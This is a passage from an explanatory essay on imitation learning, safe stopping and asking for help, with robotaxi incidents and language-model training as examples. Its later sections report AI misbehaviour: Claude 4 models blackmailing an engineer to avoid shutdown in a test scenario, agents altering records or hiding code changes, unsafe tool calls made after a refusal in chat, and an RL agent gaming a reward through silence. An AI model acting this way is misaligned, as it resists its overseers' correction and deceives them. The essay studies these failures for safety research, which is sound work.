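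### Stopping when the demonstrations allow different actions

Goel and colleagues approach the problem from the demonstrations themselves. A new state is a reason to stop if policies that all fit the recordings would take different actions there. Their method, SeqRejectron, works as follows for an expert who always takes the same action in the same state:

1. Collect recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, and recordings of the same expert's states alone in the new environment.
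2. Keep every candidate policy that matches all the recorded actions.
3. Choose one of these policies to control the robot.
4. Use the recordings from the new environment to select a small group of the other policies as validators.
5. At each step, compare the validators' actions with the controlling policy's action. Continue if they all match, and stop at the first difference.

In the dark corridor, one validator might creep forward while another stops, and the robot stops because they disagree. At the new poster, the validators might all go straight ahead, so the robot continues. This depends on the set of candidates, and if the set is so flexible that some of its policies turn around at a poster, the robot may stop there too.

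The method must meet two requirements. **Completeness** means the robot rarely stops in the training environment. **Soundness** means that, in the new environment, the robot's expected cost before it stops is at most slightly higher than the expert's over the same steps. Both are needed because a robot could be sound by never leaving the dock, or complete by never stopping, even if its cost in the new environment is too high.

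A small group of validators is enough, by a symmetry argument. Suppose we draw 19 validators and one challenger at random from the same pool of policies. Each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to differ from the controlling policy, so the challenger differs before every validator does at most one time in 20. Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to extend this to every challenger in the pool, including the expert's true policy, which the learner can't identify. The number of validators needed therefore depends on how often we accept stopping late, not on the length of the run.

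With n recordings of each kind, the stopping rate in training and the extra cost in the new environment both shrink roughly like

√(log |Π| / n),

where |Π| is again the number of candidate policies and the extra cost is a fraction of the highest possible cost of a run. This rate is horizon-free under the same conditions as Foster and colleagues' result for cloning. Treating each step as a separate problem would require about H² times as many recordings. But the rate is slower than for cloning in an unchanged environment. Halving the error takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many.

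When the expert acts partly at random, a single difference in actions means little, so the method adds up the differences between the policies' action probabilities and stops when the total passes a threshold. This takes more data, and the amount needed grows at least as fast as 1/ε³ for an error of ε, even in a one-step task. If no candidate matches the expert exactly, the error can also stay near √Δ, where Δ is the chance that the best candidate departs from the expert during a run. If the best candidate departs in 1% of runs, the error could stay around 10%.

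### Two demands on the hospital

The method needs recordings of the expert's states in the new environment, so an expert must already have worked there. Goel and colleagues suggest dashcam footage from a new city, which shows what good drivers saw but not how they steered. The hospital would need video of the porter driving in the dark. If nobody has driven there in the dark, the validators may still disagree and stop the robot, but the theorem no longer guarantees that they will.

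The basic guarantee also counts costs only until the robot stops, so it ignores what happens after a robot stops with one wheel over the edge, even though the robot may fall. Goel and colleagues address this with a second version, in which the expert takes over after the stop and the cost of the whole run counts. The robot then has to stop while the expert can still recover, which is close to requiring that it stop in a viable state. However, this version assumes that an expert is ready to take over immediately.

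Neither version guarantees that the robot will be useful in the new environment. Completeness limits stops only in the training environment, so a robot that stopped at the start of every delivery in the dark would still satisfy both requirements.

Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. The training data came from calm conditions, and the test added wind and a stronger initial push. With 30 recordings of each kind, three validators and a suitable threshold, the lander almost never handed over control in calm conditions but often did in the wind. The simplified version chose its validators by a rule of thumb, so the test supports the idea more than the theorem.

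### Asking a mentor

A learner that can ask an expert questions doesn't need recordings from the new environment. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can either act or ask a mentor at each step. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the learner never observes. The product of these probabilities is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the aim is to keep it close to the mentor's.

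This is much stricter than the usual goal in online learning, which is for the average error per step to approach zero. A robot that falls once in its first 100 deliveries and once more in the next million would have a very low average error, but the first fall would probably destroy it.

The learner also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization:

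|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

Here μ is the probability that an action avoids catastrophe, m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. The assumption is that the mentor's action in a similar situation is almost as safe as the right one. The learner doesn't need to know L. The assumption fails if two situations that look alike require opposite actions, as could happen with a corridor that has a stairwell and one that has a dark carpet in the same place.

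Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner must in general keep asking the mentor for help at a constant rate or face almost certain catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor would always have avoided catastrophe. Roughly, if new kinds of hazard keep appearing, the mentor's old answers don't cover them, and a learner that asks less and less often has to guess.

But if the mentor's policy comes from a known set that is simple enough to learn, there is an algorithm whose total added risk and rate of asking for help both approach zero as the number of steps grows. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force before the learner has worked out the rule. Some very simple rules don't meet this condition. If the porter brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than some exact distance, an adversary can keep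 forcing mistakes by presenting distances nearer and nearer to the cutoff. Such rules become learnable if the situations are random enough that an adversary can't choose them exactly.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to learners that must also earn reward, in an environment that never resets. In the paper's example, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which without help. The paper's algorithm mostly follows an ordinary learning method but asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Both its rate of asking and its average shortfall from the mentor's reward approach zero, even with infinitely many possible states.

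The average shortfall can take a very long time to approach zero. The bound on the total shortfall grows with the number of steps T roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound on the average shortfall takes 64 times as many steps for n = 2, and about 4 million times as many for n = 10. A camera image usually needs far more than ten dimensions.

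Cohen and Hutter's earlier mentor-querying agents (2020) instead use Bayesian inference. Each agent starts with a set of possible models of the world, updates their probabilities as it learns, and uses them to decide when to ask the mentor. Plaut and colleagues explain that this works only if the initial set contains the true world or a good approximation, and if the updates are feasible to compute. A small set makes the updates easy to compute but is rarely realistic. If none of its models includes power cuts, the agent has no sound basis for deciding when to ask about one.

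The reward guarantees also differ. According to Plaut and colleagues, the guarantees for Cohen and Hutter's agents compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current state, so an agent that has made an irreparable mistake can still meet the standard by doing as well as possible from then on. The 2025 guarantee also counts the reward lost by reaching a worse state than the mentor would have.

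All these results limit how often a learner asks, but they assume the mentor answers before the learner has to act. That assumption can fail when robots in a fleet ask at the same time.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, sometimes after requesting confirmation from remote staff that it was safe.

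In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) said its cars wait until someone answers their requests. The first signals failed around noon and caused the fleet no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above usual and answers slowed, so some cars stayed at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area, and the fleet made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest, staff or others retrieved the car manually. The total includes stops caused by traffic and other drivers, not just those where a car was waiting for confirmation.

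Waymo knew of two cases where first responders had to move a car themselves. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) covers a hearing where a city supervisor described video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind stalled cars. Stanford CIS, a center at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move the cars in a particular order.

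A dark signal was, strictly speaking, a familiar state, because Waymo had given the cars a rule for it and the system had coped with smaller outages. The number of simultaneous requests for help was new. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive every minute, 300 cars are waiting after half an hour, and the next one waits seven and a half minutes. Each request may be sensible by itself, but that many waiting cars block the streets.

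Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in such requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations and rely more on their own rule. This should reduce the backlog, but it also means that people check less often whether the rule is right at a particular intersection.

### The pullover that dragged a pedestrian

Stopping was the right response in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, but a robotaxi from the company Cruise didn't stay stopped. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed what followed from the engineering investigation that Cruise commissioned:

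| Time after the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 seconds | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 seconds | The car starts to pull over and drags her |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect, with the pullover already under way |
| 5.8 seconds | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
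| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet |

Cruise gave the same explanation in its statement. The car classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It also failed to detect from its map that it was already in the outermost lane. In its recall notice, quoted by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Cruise described the defect as pulling over "instead of remaining stationary" in certain circumstances. The recall covered software on 950 vehicles.

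Cruise called the robotaxi's collision with the pedestrian unavoidable. But Koopman, citing the investigation, writes that the car could have avoided touching her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact.

The car dragged the pedestrian trapped under it after mistaking an unusual situation for a familiar kind of collision and carrying out the response designed for that kind. A system that asks for help only when it is unsure can't prevent this if it is confidently wrong. There were warning signs. The car had repeatedly lost track of the pedestrian just before impact, and one of its cameras showed her legs throughout. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed permission from remote staff before moving again. A fixed rule to stay still after any possible collision with a person would have the same effect, without relying on the car to recognize what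 was underneath it.

The car could have kept pulling over for up to 100 feet, but a cruder check limited the harm. The car stopped early because it sensed its wheels slipping, although it still had not detected that someone was trapped.

Both cases show how important the fallback is, although neither directly tests a policy learned from demonstrations, because engineers at least partly designed the behavior that caused the trouble. Waymo's cars waited where driving on would often have been better. Cruise's car should have waited, but it tried to pull over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman notes that this term only means a stable stop and doesn't guarantee the lowest risk.

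The hospital therefore has to decide what its robot should do after detecting a problem. Stopping in the left lane during a power cut is probably safe if the corridor is empty. If a fire caused the power cut, the robot may be blocking the way to the stairs.

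## Do the same limits apply to language models?

A chatbot can also reach a state its demonstrators never visited, such as the middle of an answer it should never have started. Developers train chatbots partly by fine-tuning them on example answers from people or a stronger model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) classifies this as behavior cloning. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Adding the token to the text gives the next state, so a 1,000-token answer has a horizon of 1,000.

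The quadratic error bound carries over. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives it for a student model that learns from a teacher model's text.

In some ways, text is easier to imitate than steering, because a model can match its demonstrator's token exactly, while a steering angle is always slightly off. Fine-tuning also uses log loss, so the horizon-free bound can apply. But people phrase the same answer in many ways, so the slower rate for stochastic experts applies. Each token leads to a known state, so the model can practice writing without a simulator. This is no longer true when it uses a browser or a database, whose responses aren't known in advance.

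The biggest difference is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large amount of general text before it sees any demonstrations. The hospital robot has no data to guide it in the right lane if nobody recorded it there. A language model has usually read something relevant, including descriptions of other people's mistakes and how they fixed them. It can draw on that text in situations its demonstrations don't cover. The text is often sensible, but nobody selected it as an example of safe conduct.

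### A teacher that scores the student's own answers

On-policy distillation is the language-model counterpart of expert correction. The student writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model scores every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which cites DAgger as an inspiration, uses the score

log(teacher's probability of the token) − log(student's probability of the token).

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is about −3.9. Training raises the average score, which is 0 when the two models agree completely. The negative of this average is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's behavior departs from the teacher's.

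DAgger needed the robot to make its mistakes in the corridor. A wrong answer to a math problem during training hurts nobody, so this method gets the benefit of training on states the model itself reaches, without the main danger.

On-policy distillation can also be efficient. Qwen3 is a family of open models whose developers reached 55.0% on AIME'24, a set of math problems, by cloning a teacher's answers. From there, reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In a replication, Thinking Machines Lab reached 60% by cloning answers to 400,000 prompts, then 70% by on-policy distillation on about 77,000. It estimates that cloning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach 70%, although that figure is extrapolated from a trend.

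In one of its examples, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The teacher model penalizes the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer follows predictably from the text before it. The score measures how the teacher would continue the text, and the teacher may also continue badly from a bad start.

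According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student's training didn't cover.

### Correcting a web agent

Many of the strongest commercial models return text without the probabilities this scoring needs. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, therefore used the teacher as an editor. Their method, WebKD, trains small models to carry out tasks in a web browser:

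1. The student clones the teacher's successful runs.
2. The student attempts the training tasks itself.
3. For each failed run, the teacher finds the first mistake.
4. From there on, the teacher rewrites the student's reasoning, notes and action at each step, based on the page the student actually saw.
5. The student trains on the corrected runs.

The teacher imitates the student's writing style, because otherwise much of the training would teach the student unfamiliar wording instead of better decisions. The table gives success rates on a benchmark of simulated websites, where the teacher, GPT-5.5, succeeded 70.9% of the time.

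| Training | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Cloning actions only | 9.7% | 12.3% | 19.4% |
| Cloning reasoning, notes and actions | 29.8% | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 30.4% | 26.5% | 20.7% |
| Teacher takes over and finishes the run | 25.6% | 25.0% | 34.3% |
| WebKD | 41.1% | 34.6% | 39.8% |

Cloning only the clicks did poorly because the agent sees just the current page and its own earlier responses, so it relies on its notes to remember earlier pages. Teacher takeovers helped only Gemma, perhaps because the runs the teacher finishes mostly show states the teacher already reaches on its own. WebKD's largest gains came from checking steps and answers and from getting out of loops, which a teacher that seldom gets stuck rarely demonstrates.

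Correcting the learner in states it reaches on its own helps language agents, as it helps robots. But the students still succeeded only about half as often as their teacher, and on live websites every method succeeded less than 8% of the time. These tests also measure competence, and an agent that orders the right item more often isn't necessarily better at declining an order it shouldn't place.

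### Safety training that covered only the first few words

In 2024, safety training had a gap much like the one in the porter's recordings. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that chat models differed from the pretrained models they came from mainly in the first few tokens of their answers to harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when made to begin with an apology and a refusal.

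This is partly due to the demonstrations. People who write example answers either help or refuse. They don't begin a harmful answer, stop halfway and then refuse, so a model trained to copy them gets no examples of recovery. Reinforcement learning doesn't provide these examples either, because once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful beginnings it would need to learn to recover from.

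Qi and colleagues created the missing examples artificially, much as ALVINN's developer did by shifting camera images. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers to 256 harmful requests. Many of these answers complied for up to 100 tokens and then refused. When an answer began with 40 harmful tokens, the original model continued with harmful content 57.0% of the time, and the fine-tuned model did so 4.5% of the time. The fine-tuned model's general usefulness fell only slightly.

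Newer models haven't entirely closed this gap. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that these models often still failed to stop once a harmful answer was well under way, even though their internal activations reflected the harm. Training can improve safety further into an answer, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that staged training on three models suppressed harmful text between tokens 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) still calls deep alignment an open problem, citing evidence that further fine-tuning tends to move a model back toward its pretraining.

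### Refusing in words and then acting

A tool call changes the state more than a few extra words do. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching requests with and without tools such as bank transfers and patient records. They counted how often a model that had refused a harmful request in chat made an unsafe tool call for the same purpose.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing, neutral instructions | Unsafe call after refusing, with safety reminders |
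|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 37% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% |

Command R's low figures are less reassuring than they look, because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of having tools, since the tool versions of the requests name specific tools, and that wording may itself encourage action. None of the five models is a leading one, but *Mind the GAP* (2026) found a similar gap in every frontier model it tested.

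Anthropic ran into the same problem with its own models. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, without tool use. They think the model relied on its pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous AI, in situations the safety training didn't cover. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name.

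The team fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests, but misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Conversations in which the AI advised a *user* facing a dilemma worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much data, even though they involved no tools and no temptation for the AI itself.

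The most efficient training data were the least like the test, which is hard to explain if imitation is just a lookup from states to actions. Explanations may help a pretrained model work out which rule the demonstrations have in common, whereas the porter's recordings include no explanation of why the robot keeps left. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. They also found that training on near-copies of the test can hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

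Coverage still mattered, since adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises improved behavior in the tests, even though the tools were useless for the task. Passing the old tests didn't rule out other failures. A later study by Anthropic describes new ones in simulated deployments, including agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, instead trained agents on comparisons between complete tool-using runs. The agents plan, explicitly check safety, and then act or refuse. The method cut harmful behavior by up to 50% in three small models, including on kinds of tasks absent from training, without making the models worse at harmless tasks.

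Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that such training can't make actions safe, because whether an action like deleting a record is harmful depends on who authorized it, while a harmful paragraph is harmful in itself. They would give each agent only the permissions its task requires and enforce those limits outside the model. Agarwal and colleagues' results count against the claim that safety training always makes agents less capable. But a 50% reduction still leaves half the harm, and a limit enforced outside the model doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

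### "Don't do anything I wouldn't do"

Developers also use imitation to restrain reinforcement learning. They start with a base policy that imitates people, train it to earn reward, and subtract a penalty for departing from the base. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, the average over the new policy's own actions of

log(new policy's probability / base policy's probability).

Suppose the base policy would veer right one time in 1,000 and the new policy always does. The penalty for that step is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The penalty is infinite for an action the base policy would never take, so it seems to rule out anything a trusted person would never do.

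*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can fail when the base policy is only an imitation of the trusted person. Suppose the porter never veers right beside the stairwell, but the imitator gives that action a probability of one in a million. A new policy that veers right with the same probability incurs no penalty, because it matches the imitator, but its divergence from the porter's actual policy is infinite.

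A careful imitator can't set such probabilities to zero. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every program that could explain the demonstrator's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. Before the first power cut, "drive like the porter" and "drive like the porter until the lights go out, then do whatever earns the most reward" fit the recordings equally well. The second program gets less weight because it is longer, but recordings made with the lights on can't rule it out.

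If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the second explanation keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. A policy that waits for the power cut and then pursues reward therefore incurs a total penalty of at most Δ × ln 2 nats, however long the behavior lasts. If Δ were 20, the limit would be about 13.9 nats. Each reward-seeking action after the power cut is evidence for the second explanation, so the imitator soon predicts more of them, and further ones add almost no penalty.

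The theorem puts Δ at

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ),

where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something. U is the reward function, E is the unprecedented event, v is the reward the policy has to exceed, ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a constant. A simple reward and a simple new event make the switch cheap. More recordings help only by using up the simple events, and the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

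This matters if a slight error in the reward makes the highest-reward policies dangerous. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting the total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse than limiting KL. Only actions that maximize the faulty reward could become more likely, even if the base were a perfect copy of the trusted person.

### The teacher who stopped talking

To test the idea, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model, as the base policy. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Each 256-token conversation had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats instead of a penalty.

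With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing back, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral (0.5). The agent used most of its budget on its first few empty messages, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent did this only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the untrained model's over the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 84.7%.

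A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behavior that the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. In longer conversations, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the average penalty per token was lower. A developer who watches only that average could miss the switch to silence.

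The experiment confirms that a reward-seeking policy can exploit simple, unlikely behavior in an imitator. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The teacher's rudeness was also far from catastrophic.

### Asking when the imitators disagree

The proposed alternative is "Don't do anything I *mightn't* do". The imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of the demonstrator and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three explanations remain for the porter's behavior in the dark:

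| Action | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Left | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest values add up to 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is the probability that the imitator asks for help. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the porter would. A KL limit relative to this imitator is then at least as strict as one relative to the porter, and veering right is impossible. The probability of asking also tends to zero over time, since the sum of its cubes over all steps is finite.

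Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a real language model. A handful of separately trained networks could approximate the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the explanation that matters. The system also needs a person available to answer its queries.

Some critics object that the principle stops working when people want a system to do something they couldn't do themselves. A cure for malaria might require many steps that no demonstrator would have taken, and judging the result may be easier than predicting a normal route to it. Cohen and colleagues partly agree, and expect their approach to allow somewhat superhuman performance but not the best possible. Others reply that rewards don't always extend reliably to new situations either.

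The paper's statement that all leading language models use a KL penalty also needs qualifying. *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* notes that developers often drop the explicit penalty when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, because they trust the resulting reward more. Models trained without the penalty avoid its flaw but also lose its protection, so their safety depends more on the reward being right.
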